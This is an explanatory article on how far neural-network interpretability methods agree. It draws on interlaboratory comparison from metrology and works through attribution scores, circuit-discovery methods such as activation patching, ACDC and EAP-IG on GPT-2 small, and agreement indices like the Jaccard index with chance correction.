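# Measuring how far interpretability methods agree, using designs from interlaboratory comparison

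## What interpretability methods produce, and how laboratories compare measurements

Interpretability research tries to explain why a trained neural network gives the outputs it does. Training sets the network's millions or billions of numerical weights, but nobody writes down the rules it follows, so researchers need special methods to find out which parts of an input mattered or which parts of the network produced the output. Many such methods exist, and two of them often give different results for the same network doing the same task. It is seldom obvious whether one is wrong, both are noisy, or they measured different things.

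In metrology, the science of measurement, laboratories have long checked whether their measurements agree by measuring the same object and comparing results. This is called an interlaboratory comparison or round robin. Applying it to interpretability is still largely a proposal and requires some background from both fields.

### A model, a task and a prompt

The standard test case in circuit research is indirect object identification (IOI). In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tested the language model GPT-2 small on unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the correct next word is "Mary". Each sentence names two people, one of them twice, and the answer is the name that occurs once. They made the sentences by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects. GPT-2 small dates from 2019 and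 is tiny by present standards, with 124 million parameters, but it does this task well. Circuit researchers have studied it more than any other model.

Wang and colleagues scored the model by the logit difference. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary (a word or piece of a word) a number called a logit, then converts the logits into probabilities. The logit difference is Mary's logit minus John's. It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences. A difference of that size makes Mary about 35 times as probable as John. The right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of the sentences.

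Most methods for looking inside the model also need a second, nearly identical prompt that doesn't produce the behaviour. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) replace the second "John" with a third name such as "Sally". After "When Mary and John went to the store, Sally gave a drink to", John and Mary are about equally likely, so the logit difference drops to roughly zero. Researchers call the first prompt clean and the second corrupted.

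### Scoring the words of the prompt

Feature attribution scores each input feature by how much it contributed to the model's output. The IOI prompt has fourteen tokens, counting the comma, so its attribution is a list of fourteen numbers. The output to explain is usually a contrast between two tokens. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022) adapted older attribution methods to explain why a model chose one token over another. For the IOI prompt, the scores would account for the gap between Mary's logit and John's, not for Mary's logit alone.

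Gradient times input is the cheapest method. The gradient is the rate at which the output changes when the input moves slightly, and the network receives each token as a list of numbers, its embedding. Write F for the logit difference, x for the token's embedding and x′ for a baseline embedding that stands for the token's absence (often zero). The score is then

(x − x′) · ∇F(x).

This can go badly wrong where the output has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable example: a function that climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the score is zero, although moving from the baseline 0 to the input 2 raised the output by 1. Their remedy, integrated gradients, replaces the gradient at the input with its average along the straight line from baseline to input:

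(x − x′) × the average of ∂F/∂x over the points x′ + α(x − x′), with α running from 0 to 1.

In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so its average is 0.5, and 2 × 0.5 gives the correct total of 1. With integrated gradients, the scores of all features always sum to the model's output for the input minus its output for the baseline.

The other two methods need no gradients. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed for any classifier, deletes random sets of words, runs the model on each mutilated sentence, and fits a linear model to the results, with more weight on the sentences closest to the original. The coefficients of the linear model are the scores. SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows the Shapley value from game theory: it adds the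 features one at a time, records how much each addition changes the output, and averages over every possible order. For feature i among n features this comes to

the sum, over every set S of other features, of s!(n − s − 1)!/n! × [f(S with i) − f(S)],

where s is the size of S and f(S) is the expected output when the model knows only the features in S. An exact computation for the IOI prompt would have to cover 2¹⁴, or 16,384, subsets of its tokens, so in practice SHAP relies on sampling or on a regression. The regression is LIME with one particular choice of weights. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's usual weights do not recover the Shapley values.

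SHAP and integrated gradients both have uniqueness proofs. Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley values satisfy three conditions they consider desirable, and Sundararajan and colleagues proved that integrated gradients are the only single-path method that treats interchangeable features alike. The theorems start from different conditions, so both can hold even when the methods disagree on a simple function. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Integrated gradients assign the whole output to the first number because it is smaller all along the path, while Shapley values split the output evenly. They call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

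Methods disagree on real sentences too. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, studied a sentence where GPT-2 small had to choose between "has" and "have". Gradient size, gradient times input, and erasure (deleting a token and measuring the change) gave three different explanations. None matched the grammatical evidence, which was the sentence's subject, "report".

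### The model as a graph

To study what happens between the prompt and the answer, which attribution does not show, researchers treat the model as a graph. GPT-2 small is a transformer with twelve layers. Each layer has twelve attention heads, which move information between token positions, and one MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each position separately. All these components read from and add to a running total called the residual stream. A component's input is therefore the sum of the outputs of everything before it, so each component's output connects directly to the input of every later component. Each of these connections is an edge in the graph.

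GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges at this level of detail: 31,320 into attention heads, 1,014 into MLPs and 157 into the final output. Most lead into heads because each head reads the stream three times, to form queries, keys and values, and each reading counts separately.

A circuit is a subgraph of these components and edges that is said to carry out one task. Wang and colleagues found theirs by hand, and it contains 26 attention heads in seven classes. In its main steps on the example prompt, some heads detect that "John" has occurred before. A second class uses that signal to turn attention away from "John", and the "name mover" heads then copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output.

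To test whether a proposed circuit really does the task, researchers ablate, or switch off, everything outside it and measure how closely the remainder reproduces the full model's behaviour. This closeness is called the circuit's faithfulness. Researchers can ablate a component by setting its value to zero, to its average over many inputs, or to the value it takes on the corrupted prompt. Wang and colleagues used averages over sentences with three unrelated names, after finding that zeros gave noisy results. Zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may depend on receiving the usual average.

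### Patching one edge

Most circuit research relies on an experiment called activation patching. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) notes that it is also called interchange intervention, causal tracing, resample ablation and causal mediation analysis. *PatchLens* (2026), an account for non-experts, describes it as two prompts and three runs of the model. For the IOI prompt, the first run uses the clean sentence, and the second uses the "Sally" sentence and stores every internal value. The third run uses the clean sentence again but replaces one internal value with the stored value from the second run. If the answer changes, that value carried information about which name was repeated.

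Applied to an edge, the experiment yields a score. In the notation of Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, it is the patched run minus the clean run:

score of an edge = output with the edge patched − output without.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the logit difference on the clean prompt is 3.5, and that it falls to 2.9 when the edge from a name mover head to the output carries its value from the "Sally" run. The score is −0.6, which means that the edge helps the model say "Mary". A positive score would mean that the edge works against the right answer. Wang and colleagues found heads that do this, so researchers usually rank edges by the absolute value of the score.

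One prompt is not enough to support a claim about the task, so researchers usually average an edge's score over a set of prompt pairs. Méloux and colleagues estimate that computing exact scores takes two model runs per edge for each prompt pair, or about 65 million runs for GPT-2 small with a thousand pairs.

Patching edges one at a time can also miss interactions between components. Wang and colleagues found "backup" name movers that take over only when the regular ones are disabled, so patching a regular name mover alone can understate its importance. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) quantifies the problem in an idealised case. If the output is a polynomial of degree three or less in the values at two places in the network, it has ten terms, three of which multiply the two values together. Patching one place at a time is blind to those three terms, which are 30%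 of the total. With five places, the share rises to 71.4%. Single-site patching was never exactly blind in the cubic class the paper went on to test, so these percentages apply only to the idealised case. Activation patching remains a central tool of the field, and the faster methods below are mostly attempts to approximate it.

### From scores to circuits

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC. It begins with the complete graph and works backwards from the output, as follows:

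1. Pick a component, and pick one of the edges leading into it.
2. Replace the value on that edge with its value from the corrupted prompt, and run the model.
3. Measure how far the predicted probabilities for the next token have moved away from those of the full model. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical distributions.
4. If the move adds less than a threshold τ to the divergence, delete the edge for good. Otherwise put it back.
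5. Go on to the next edge, with all earlier deletions still in force.

The edges that remain form the circuit. On a task where GPT-2 small has to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which earlier manual work had found. Because of the fifth step, whether an edge is kept depends on what the algorithm has already removed, and Conmy and colleagues report one case in which the order of testing affected the result. The method also needs at least one run for every edge it tests.

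Edge attribution patching (EAP) avoids the long search. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimate all the patching scores at once from two forward runs and one backward run, the backward run being the computation that yields gradients. For an edge whose sender has output a on the clean prompt and a′ on the corrupted one, the estimate is

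(a′ − a) · g,

where g is the gradient of the logit difference with respect to the receiver's input on the clean prompt. This is gradient times input again, moved from the words of the prompt to the inside of the network. It treats the output as a straight line between the two values, and often the output is not one. On a small model that completes Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found that EAP's estimates accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in the true patching scores (R² = 0.27). EAP still beat ACDC overall at recovering the circuits that people had found by hand.

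Since EAP has the form of gradient times input, it also inherits the trouble with flat regions, and Hanna and colleagues applied the matching cure. Their EAP-IG, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, averages the gradient over m steps between the corrupted and the clean prompt:

(a′ − a) · (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₘ)/m,

where gₖ is the gradient when the model receives a blend of the two prompts' embeddings, a fraction k/m of the way from corrupted to clean. They use m = 5. To continue the invented example, let the sender's value go from 2 on the clean prompt to 0.5 on the corrupted one, a difference of −1.5. If the gradient on the clean prompt is 0.2, EAP's estimate is −0.3, half the true score of −0.6. If the gradients at the five steps are 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, their average is 0.4 and EAP-IG gives −0.6. (The numbers are rigged to come out exactly; real ones do not.) The averaging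 also lets EAP-IG work with the KL divergence as its output measure. EAP cannot do that, because on the clean prompt the divergence from the full model is zero and so is its gradient.

The name EAP-IG refers to more than one method. Méloux and colleagues distinguish a version that blends the prompts' embeddings from one that blends the internal activations directly. In *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) give a formula of the second kind and call it simply EAP-IG. Their software library offers thirteen discovery algorithms and recommends EAP-IG as the default. A reader who sees "we used EAP-IG" in a paper cannot tell from the name alone exactly what the researchers computed.

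*Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) introduced edge pruning, which learns the circuit through training. The model's weights stay frozen, and each edge gets an adjustable mask between 0 and 1. An edge carries its clean value when its mask is 1, its corrupted value when the mask is 0, and a mixture of the two in between. Training adjusts all the masks together, with one penalty for moving away from the full model's predictions and another for keeping too many edges. Because the masks change jointly, the method can take account of edges that matter only in combination. Each circuit needs its own training run, but Bhaskar and colleagues still managed to apply the method to a model with 13 billion parameters.

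All of these methods need a cut-off, because scores and masks vary continuously but a circuit either contains an edge or leaves it out. ACDC applies its threshold τ during the search. Edge pruning rounds its masks at a cut-off such as 0.5. EAP sorts the edges by the size of their scores and keeps the top n. Hanna and colleagues replace the sorting with a greedy search, which they found gives more faithful circuits, and then remove any component left without an incoming or an outgoing edge. They look for circuits holding 1–2% of the edges, or roughly 325 to 650 for GPT-2 small, but the scores don't determine that number. Two teams with identical scores can therefore publish different circuits. For example, if five edges score 0.60, 0.31, 0.12, 0.11 and 0.02, a cut-off of 0.10 keeps four of them and a cut-off of 0.115 keeps three.

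### Why laboratories send the same object round

A laboratory can learn how much its instrument's readings vary by repeating a measurement. Repetition cannot reveal that the instrument reads 10% too high, because every reading will be 10% too high. Comparing results with other laboratories can reveal such an error. *Interlaboratory Comparisons* (Guthrie, 2007), an encyclopedia article from the US standards institute NIST, lists three main purposes for these comparisons: to assess the random variation across a population of laboratories, to find the systematic differences among a fixed set of them, or to establish the value of some property of the object being measured.

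*Interlaboratory comparison of XRF analysis on thin films* (Wählisch, Streeck and colleagues, 2026) reports a typical round robin, in which nine laboratories, including several of the main makers of X-ray instruments, received 17 samples. Most of the samples were 18-millimetre squares of silicon wafer with a metal or oxide coating between about ten nanometres and one micrometre thick. X-ray fluorescence (XRF) identifies the elements in such a coating, and how much of each is present, from the X-rays they give off under irradiation. Following written instructions, the laboratories measured each sample ten times at its centre, without preparing it first, and reported the results in micrograms per square centimetre. Germany's national metrology institute, PTB, anonymised the results. Their relative standard deviation, a measure of spread, ranged from about 3% to 17% depending on the sample,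 and tended to be highest for thick alloys. In alloys, the X-rays from one element can set off further X-rays from another, and the analysis has to correct for this.

Each laboratory received its own copy, cut from the same production batch, instead of measuring a single object in turn. The organisers checked a small number of copies and assumed that all of them were alike.

The measurand is the quantity that a measurement is meant to determine, fully specified. In the study, it was the mass of an element per unit area. The thickness of the cobalt layer would have been a different measurand, and a laboratory would have to assume a density to convert between the two. Loose specification can make results appear to disagree when they don't, and the IOI task may be an example. Wang and colleagues' 99.3% is the share of sentences in which Mary outscores John. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*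 (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for the same model on the same task. If that figure counts only the sentences in which Mary outscores every other token, the two figures can both be right.

Repeatability is the spread of results when one team repeats one method under the same conditions. AgroParisTech's teaching page *Repeatability/Reproducibility* lists these conditions as the same procedure, operators, measuring system and place, within a short time. In the X-ray study, the ten repeats in each laboratory measured repeatability. Reproducibility is the spread when different teams apply the same written method to the same object, which corresponds to the spread across the nine laboratories in that study. It is normally larger than repeatability because it includes the differences between laboratories as well as the noise within each one.

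Neither spread shows whether the results are right, since nine laboratories can share the same error. Checking that requires a reference material, an object whose relevant property is known well enough to test methods against. In the X-ray study, one of the cobalt films could serve as a reference material. PTB had determined its value, 63.7 micrograms per square centimetre, with a specially calibrated method traceable to the International System of Units. Every participant received this value in advance and could use it for calibration. When no trusted value is available, laboratories can combine all their results into a consensus value, a single estimate with an uncertainty. This raises the statistical questions of how to weight the results and what to do when they scatter more than their stated uncertainties allow.

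### Lining up the two fields

In interpretability, the object being measured is a trained model and a task, the measurement procedure is the discovery or attribution method, and the laboratory is the research team. The other terms follow from these three. This correspondence is a working proposal that neither field has adopted.

| Metrology | Interpretability |
|---|---|
| Object | A trained model and a task, such as GPT-2 small with a fixed set of IOI prompt pairs |
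| Measurand | The quantity the method is meant to find, such as an edge's average patching score over those pairs |
| Measurement procedure | A method with all its settings: output measure, type of ablation, threshold |
| Laboratory | A research team with its own code and habits |
| Repeatability | The spread when one team reruns one method |
| Reproducibility | The spread when several teams apply the same written method |
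| Reference material | A model whose mechanism is known because somebody built it in |
| Consensus value | One set of scores, or one circuit, computed from several results |

Interpretability teams can study exact copies of a model's weights, whereas pieces of a wafer sent to different laboratories may differ. The task, which is also part of the object of measurement, is less well defined. Wang and colleagues generated IOI sentences from 15 templates, Conmy and colleagues used a version with a single template, and Bhaskar and colleagues tested on one with 30. A paper could describe any of these as "IOI on GPT-2 small", so a round robin would have to circulate the prompts along with the weights.

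JCGM's *VIM definitions with informative annotations*, the online edition of the international vocabulary of metrology, distinguishes a measurement method, which is the general approach, from a measurement procedure, which is the detailed recipe. ACDC is a method, and it becomes a procedure once a team states the threshold, the set of corrupted prompts and the order of testing. Two teams can be said to have done the same thing only when their work is specified at that level of detail.

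Repeatability also works differently here. An X-ray detector gives a slightly different count every time, whereas a program run twice on the same data with the same random seed should return the same circuit, which makes the spread zero and uninformative. Repeatability is a useful measure only if something varies between runs, and the natural choice is the sample of prompts. Méloux and colleagues already describe circuit discovery this way. Their target is an edge's average score over the whole population of prompt pairs, which any finite dataset can only estimate.

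Interpretability methods differ most from laboratory measurements in the form of their results. An X-ray laboratory reports a number with a unit, such as micrograms, so one laboratory's result can be subtracted from another's. Attribution scores are also numbers, but different methods put them on different scales. A circuit is a set of edges, so subtracting one circuit from another does not give a quantity with a unit.

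## How to put a number on agreement

Results from different methods have no common unit, so researchers score agreement with an index, usually one that is 1 for identical results and 0 for results with nothing in common. The same pair of results can score perfectly on one index and poorly on another, and most indices score chance agreement well above 0.

### Comparing attribution scores

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who use attribution methods at work. All but one thought that raw scores from different methods can't be compared directly. They cared more about whether two methods pick the same top features (21 of the 25), give them the same sign (19), put them in the same order (18), and agree on the order of particular features of interest (16). One had seen a bankruptcy count towards refusing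 a loan in one explanation and against refusing it in another.

Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. Four of them use only each method's top k features, meaning the k features with the largest scores when signs are ignored:

- Feature agreement is the share of the k features that appear in both top-k lists.
- Rank agreement is the share that appear in both lists at the same position.
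- Sign agreement is the share that appear in both lists with the same sign.
- Signed rank agreement is the share that match in both position and sign.

Two more use the whole list, or any set of features the user cares about:

- Rank correlation is Spearman's coefficient, 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of features and d is the difference between a feature's two ranks. It runs from −1 to 1.
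- Pairwise rank agreement is the share of all pairs of features that both methods put in the same order.

Here are invented scores from two methods for six tokens of the IOI prompt.

| Token | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Mary | +2.0 | +0.50 |
| John (second mention) | +0.9 | −0.20 |
| John (first mention) | −0.6 | −0.30 |
| gave | +0.3 | +0.01 |
| store | +0.2 | +0.04 |
| drink | +0.1 | +0.05 |

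With k = 3, both methods pick "Mary" and the two mentions of "John", so feature agreement is 1. Only "Mary" has the same position in both lists, so rank agreement is 1/3. The second "John" has opposite signs, so sign agreement is 2/3. Feature agreement does not reflect this difference in sign, which is arguably the most important difference between the lists, since the repeated name helps the model predict "Mary" according to A and hurts according to B.

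The squared differences in rank add up to 10, so the rank correlation is 1 − 60/210 = 0.71. Eight of those ten points come from "gave" and "drink", two tokens to which both methods give little weight. The result also depends on whether the ranking takes sign into account, which the definition doesn't specify. Ranking the tokens by absolute value gives 0.71, but ranking them from most positive to most negative gives 0.43.

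Even unrelated methods would score above zero on most of these measures. If both rankings were random, feature agreement would average k/n and rank agreement 1/n. If the signs were random too, sign agreement would average half of k/n. The table compares the example with these chance levels. It also gives the chance levels for one of Krishna and colleagues' tests, which used the top five of seven features in a dataset on criminal defendants.

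| Measure | Invented example | Chance, top 3 of 6 | Chance, top 5 of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Sign agreement | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Rank agreement | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Signed rank agreement | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Rank correlation | 0.71 | 0 | 0 |

When each method lists five of seven features, feature agreement cannot fall below 0.6, because each leaves out only two features and any two lists must share at least three. Krishna and colleagues found that methods scored somewhat higher on feature agreement and pairwise rank agreement than on the other four measures in this test. Those two measures have the highest chance levels, which explains at least part of the difference. Krishna and colleagues also found lower agreement on a credit dataset with twenty features, and they suggest this is because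 more features allow more possible rankings, which makes matches less likely.

### Comparing circuits

The usual index for circuits is the Jaccard index, also called intersection over union (IoU). It divides the number of edges that two circuits share by the number that appear in either:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

J gives lower numbers than many readers expect. If two 100-edge circuits share 50 edges, each contains half of the other's edges, but their union has 150 edges, so J is only 0.33. For any two circuits of equal size that share a fraction s of their edges, J = s/(2 − s). *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) compares circuits found on two versions of a dataset and reports, for three models, a mean edge overlap above 0.91 and an IoU above 0.83. Since s = 0.91 gives J = 0.835, these two figures are probably the same result expressed on different scales.

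The Jaccard index also counts a marginal edge as heavily as a crucial one. In the earlier example on cut-offs, the five edges had scores of 0.60, 0.31, 0.12, 0.11 and 0.02. One team kept the top four and another kept the top three, so J = 3/4 = 0.75. The weighted Jaccard index replaces the counts with sums of weights. With the scores as weights, it is 1.03/1.14 = 0.90, which better reflects how little the teams differ.

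*MINAR* (He, Jenne and colleagues, 2026) uses the weighted index on graph neural networks, which take graphs as input. Each edge in its circuits links two individual neurons, so the edge is weighted by the absolute value of the corresponding model weight. In a language model, an edge between two attention heads represents many weights, so an attribution score is the more natural choice. When two methods score the same edge differently, the index becomes the sum of each edge's smaller score divided by the sum of each edge's larger score. This makes the index depend on scale, so two methods would get 0.5 instead of 1 if one's scores were exactly double the other's. Rescaling each method's scores to add up to 1 removes this problem, though a few very large scores can still dominate the result.

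### Circuits of different sizes

If a 100-edge circuit lies wholly inside a 1,000-edge circuit, their Jaccard index is 100/1,000, or 0.1, and they may be the same finding at different cut-offs. Two 1,000-edge circuits that share 182 edges also have an index of about 0.1, but more than four-fifths of each circuit's edges are missing from the other.

Containment, the share of one circuit's edges that the other also has, separates the two cases. It has one value for each direction. The nested circuits score 1.0 and 0.1, and the equal-sized circuits score 0.18 in both directions. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) report containment alongside the Jaccard index because that index cannot show that one circuit is a subset of another.

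If one of the circuits is a trusted reference, the same two shares are called recall and precision. Recall is the share of the reference's edges that a method found, and precision is the share of the method's edges that belong to the reference. Recall alone favours large circuits, since the complete model has a recall of 1, and precision alone favours small ones. Earlier manual work had already found all 68 edges that ACDC kept on the task of completing a year, so ACDC's precision was perfect, but this does not show how many edges it missed. The reference used by He and colleagues was unusually good, a ten-parameter circuit that theory predicts for a network trained to find shortest paths. All but one of their scoring methods recovered it from a graph of 18,240 edges.

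### Overlap by chance

Suppose that a model has N edges and that two circuits contain fractions p and q of them, their densities. If both were random, they would share about pqN edges, and their union would have about (p + q − pq)N. The Jaccard index expected by chance is therefore about

J₀ = pq/(p + q − pq).

J₀, the overlap expected by chance, is 1.5% when both circuits hold 3% of the edges and 33% when both hold half. An overlap of 30% would therefore be far above chance for the sparse circuits and slightly below it for the dense ones. Ecologists have the same problem when they compare the sites where two species occur, and *Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods for biological presence-absence data* develops significance tests for it, starting from the assumption that the two species are independent.

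A published case shows why the calculation matters. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found two circuits for the IOI task in GPT-2 small, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges out of about 32,500. They share 96 edges, and their union has 2,351, so J = 4.1%. Chen and colleagues call this close to the overlap expected by chance. But two random circuits of these sizes would share

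1,158 × 1,289 / 32,491 ≈ 46 edges,

which gives a J₀ of 1.9%. The observed overlap is about twice that. It is also too large to be a fluke, because the number of edges shared by random circuits has a standard deviation of about 6.5, and 96 is more than seven standard deviations above 46.

This calculation treats every edge in the model as equally likely to appear in a circuit, which is unrealistic. Méloux and colleagues extracted 330 circuits from GPT-2 small for a single task while varying the method's settings, and only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any of them. Two random 100-edge circuits drawn from all 32,491 edges would share 0.3 edges on average, and about three in four such pairs would share none. Two circuits of the same size drawn from only those 464 edges would share about 22, for a Jaccard index of 12%.

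The comparison with chance also depends on how many edges were realistic candidates. If there were only about 15,500, chance alone would produce the observed overlap of 96 edges. In a separate series of twenty runs, Chen and colleagues' method used 7,382 different edges. Random circuits drawn from a pool of that size would share about 202 edges, so 96 would be less than half the chance level. That would not be surprising, because Chen and colleagues had trained their method to avoid reusing edges from circuits it had already found. The pool of 7,382 is not quite right either, since more runs would enlarge it and some of its edges turn up far more often than others. "Twice chance" is correct if all edges are equally likely, and any such figure should be reported with its assumption.

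A permutation null replaces the formula with simulation, which lets researchers build in more realistic assumptions. They draw many random pairs of circuits, compute J for each pair, and see where the observed value falls among the results. Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, did this to compare two variants of edge attribution patching. They drew 500 random edge sets of the right size from each method's pool of edges and used the 99th percentile of the overlaps as their threshold. On one model, the two variants' 200-edge circuits had an average Jaccard index of 0.43, against a threshold of 0.031. A stricter simulation could also keep the number of edges in each layer fixed, which would show whether two methods agree on specific edges or merely both favour late layers.

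Once J₀ is known, a simple formula puts the overlap on a corrected scale:

(J − J₀)/(1 − J₀).

The result is 0 at the chance level, 1 for identical circuits and negative for circuits that overlap less than chance. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement between two human raters, has the same form. J₀ should be the average of the random overlaps, not their 99th percentile. For Chen and colleagues' two circuits, the formula gives (0.041 − 0.019)/(1 − 0.019), or about 0.02. If we assume that all edges are equally likely, the overlap is clearly above chance but still very small.

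Correcting for chance does not solve the problem of unequal sizes. The 100-edge circuit inside the 1,000-edge one still scores 0.098, because two circuits of those sizes cannot have a Jaccard index above 0.1.

### Edges, components and neurons

Researchers can also compare circuits by their components, the attention heads and MLPs that the edges connect, which usually gives a much higher figure. Chen and colleagues' two circuits overlap by 4.1% on edges but by 64.2% on components. Most of the difference is due to chance, because the circuits use 67.7% and 73.0% of all components, and random selections of that size would overlap by about 54%.

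Edges show more agreement than components under one way of allowing for chance and less under the other. Overlap is 2.1 times the chance level for edges and 1.2 times for components, but on the corrected scale edges score 0.02 and components 0.22. A ratio to chance can be large only where chance overlap is small, which favours edges. Feldhus and colleagues report a similar reversal when comparing ACDC with a gradient-based method on the model Gemma-3-12B. Edge overlap was 0.02, or 7.9 times their threshold, while component overlap was 0.31, or 2.8 times the threshold. Publishing both J and J₀ lets readers calculate either measure.

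Comparing circuits by their components may not distinguish one task from another. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares circuits for six tasks. In the Gemma-2 models, circuits found with EAP-IG had a component-level Jaccard index between 0.62 and 1.00 for every pair of tasks, and the circuits for IOI and a Boolean logic task had the same components. Neuron-level overlap was at most 0.19 in every model, except between two closely related question-answering tasks. A component overlap of 0.7 between two methods is therefore weak evidence that they agree if circuits for unrelated tasks overlap just as much.

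Token positions raise the same issue. Feldhus and colleagues' methods treat a connection between two heads as a different edge at each pair of positions in the prompt, but they merge these edges before computing the overlap. Without merging, two circuits that use the same connection at different positions would count as disagreeing.

### Whether circuits do the same thing

Two circuits with few edges in common may still produce the same outputs. The direct test is to run both on the same prompts and measure how often they give the same answer. Comparing their accuracies is not enough, because two circuits that are each right on 90% of prompts could give different answers on as many as 20% of them. Their rate of agreement should be compared with the rate expected if their mistakes were unrelated, which for these two circuits is 82% on a task with two possible answers (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).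 The KL divergence between their predictions is a more sensitive measure because it also reflects differences in confidence.

Matching outputs are weak evidence of agreement when both circuits are almost perfectly faithful, since two circuits that reproduce the model on every prompt must also match each other. Running each circuit on the inputs used to find the other is a stricter test. Bayat Makou and colleagues did this for a task in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C again, and must continue with D. They used ACDC to find separate circuits for rarer and more common words in five models. In the largest, with 1.4 billion parameters, circuits for words of different frequency had an average Jaccard index of 0.37, only slightly below the 0.39 from repeated searches with words of the same frequency.

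The circuits for rarer words were correct on 92.1% of the prompts with common words, while the circuits for common words were correct on 71.7% of the prompts with rarer words. A symmetric index cannot show this difference. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute it to size, because the circuits for rarer words were larger and contained many of the edges in the circuits for common words.

A circuit borrowed from other inputs may also score low because the target inputs are harder. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) allows for this by computing a shortfall, which is the faithfulness of the circuit found on the target inputs minus that of the borrowed circuit, both measured on the target inputs. A shortfall of 0 means the two circuits are equally faithful on those inputs.

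Functional tests need a chance level as well. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared each circuit with 100 random sets of the same number of edges, and every circuit beat all 100. This test is fairly easy to pass because the random edges did not have to connect to one another.

How researchers run a circuit can matter even more. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of any component that has at least one edge in the circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges. It also makes different circuits behave alike, because two circuits with the same sending components become identical even if they share no edges. Researchers who compare circuits by function should therefore keep only the selected edges and report how they ablate the rest.

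### A minimum set of figures

A paper that compares two circuits should report at least the figures in the table below, which uses Chen and colleagues' pair as an example. The chance values assume that all edges, or all components, are equally likely.

| Figure to report | Value for the 96-edge case |
|---|---|
| Size of each circuit, and number of possible edges | 1,158 and 1,289, out of 32,491 |
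| Shared edges, and number expected by chance | 96, against 46 |
| Jaccard index on edges, and its chance value | 4.1%, against 1.9% |
| Containment in each direction | 8.3% and 7.4% |
| Jaccard index on components, and its chance value | 64.2%, against 54% |
| Jaccard index between repeated runs of one method | 18.5% (two random seeds, no penalty for overlap) |
| Performance of each circuit, and type of ablation | 100% and 100%, with zeros |
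| Performance on the other circuit's inputs, if they differ | Not applicable: same task and prompts |

The repeated runs show how much each method agrees with itself, and two methods can hardly be expected to agree with each other more than that. Feldhus and colleagues estimate this ceiling by splitting the prompts into two random halves, finding a circuit on each half, and computing the overlap. They repeat this ten times. The ceiling depends on the amount of data. For Gemma-3-12B rating Yelp reviews, it was 22.4% with 145 prompt pairs and 46.5% with 500. An overlap of 20% between two methods would therefore be close to the ceiling with 145 pairs, but less than half of it with 500.

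For attribution scores, the minimum to report is the number of features (n), the value of k, feature agreement alongside its chance level of k/n, sign agreement, and a rank correlation, with a note on whether the ranking ignores signs.

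## How much the methods agree in practice

In published comparisons, agreement between interpretability methods ranges from almost none to nearly perfect. Much of that range comes from differences in the number of features, the size of the circuits and the amount of data, so an agreement figure means little without those details. Few studies report how much agreement to expect by chance, but readers can usually estimate it from the feature counts and circuit sizes.

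### Tables, text and images

After their interviews, Krishna and colleagues measured agreement among six attribution methods: LIME, KernelSHAP (the regression form of SHAP), the plain gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the input. Two of their four datasets were tables, covering 4,937 criminal defendants and 1,000 loan applicants. On each table they trained a logistic regression, a neural network and two kinds of tree model. They also explained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, and a recurrent network that sorts news items by topic.

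Random error probably has little effect on the results for the tabular data. Krishna and colleagues raised the number of samples until the scores stopped changing much, and for the data on defendants, they ran KernelSHAP on all 128 subsets of the seven features, which gives exact Shapley values.

On the defendants' data, the gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed closely with integrated gradients. Every other pairing of these four methods disagreed strongly, probably because gradient times input and integrated gradients multiply by the feature's distance from its baseline and the other two methods do not. For example, in a linear model with output 0.5a + 0.1b, where a = 1, b = 20 and the baseline is zero, the gradient ranks a first (0.5 against 0.1) and gradient times input ranks b first (2.0 against 0.5). Both rankings are correct under their own method's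 definition.

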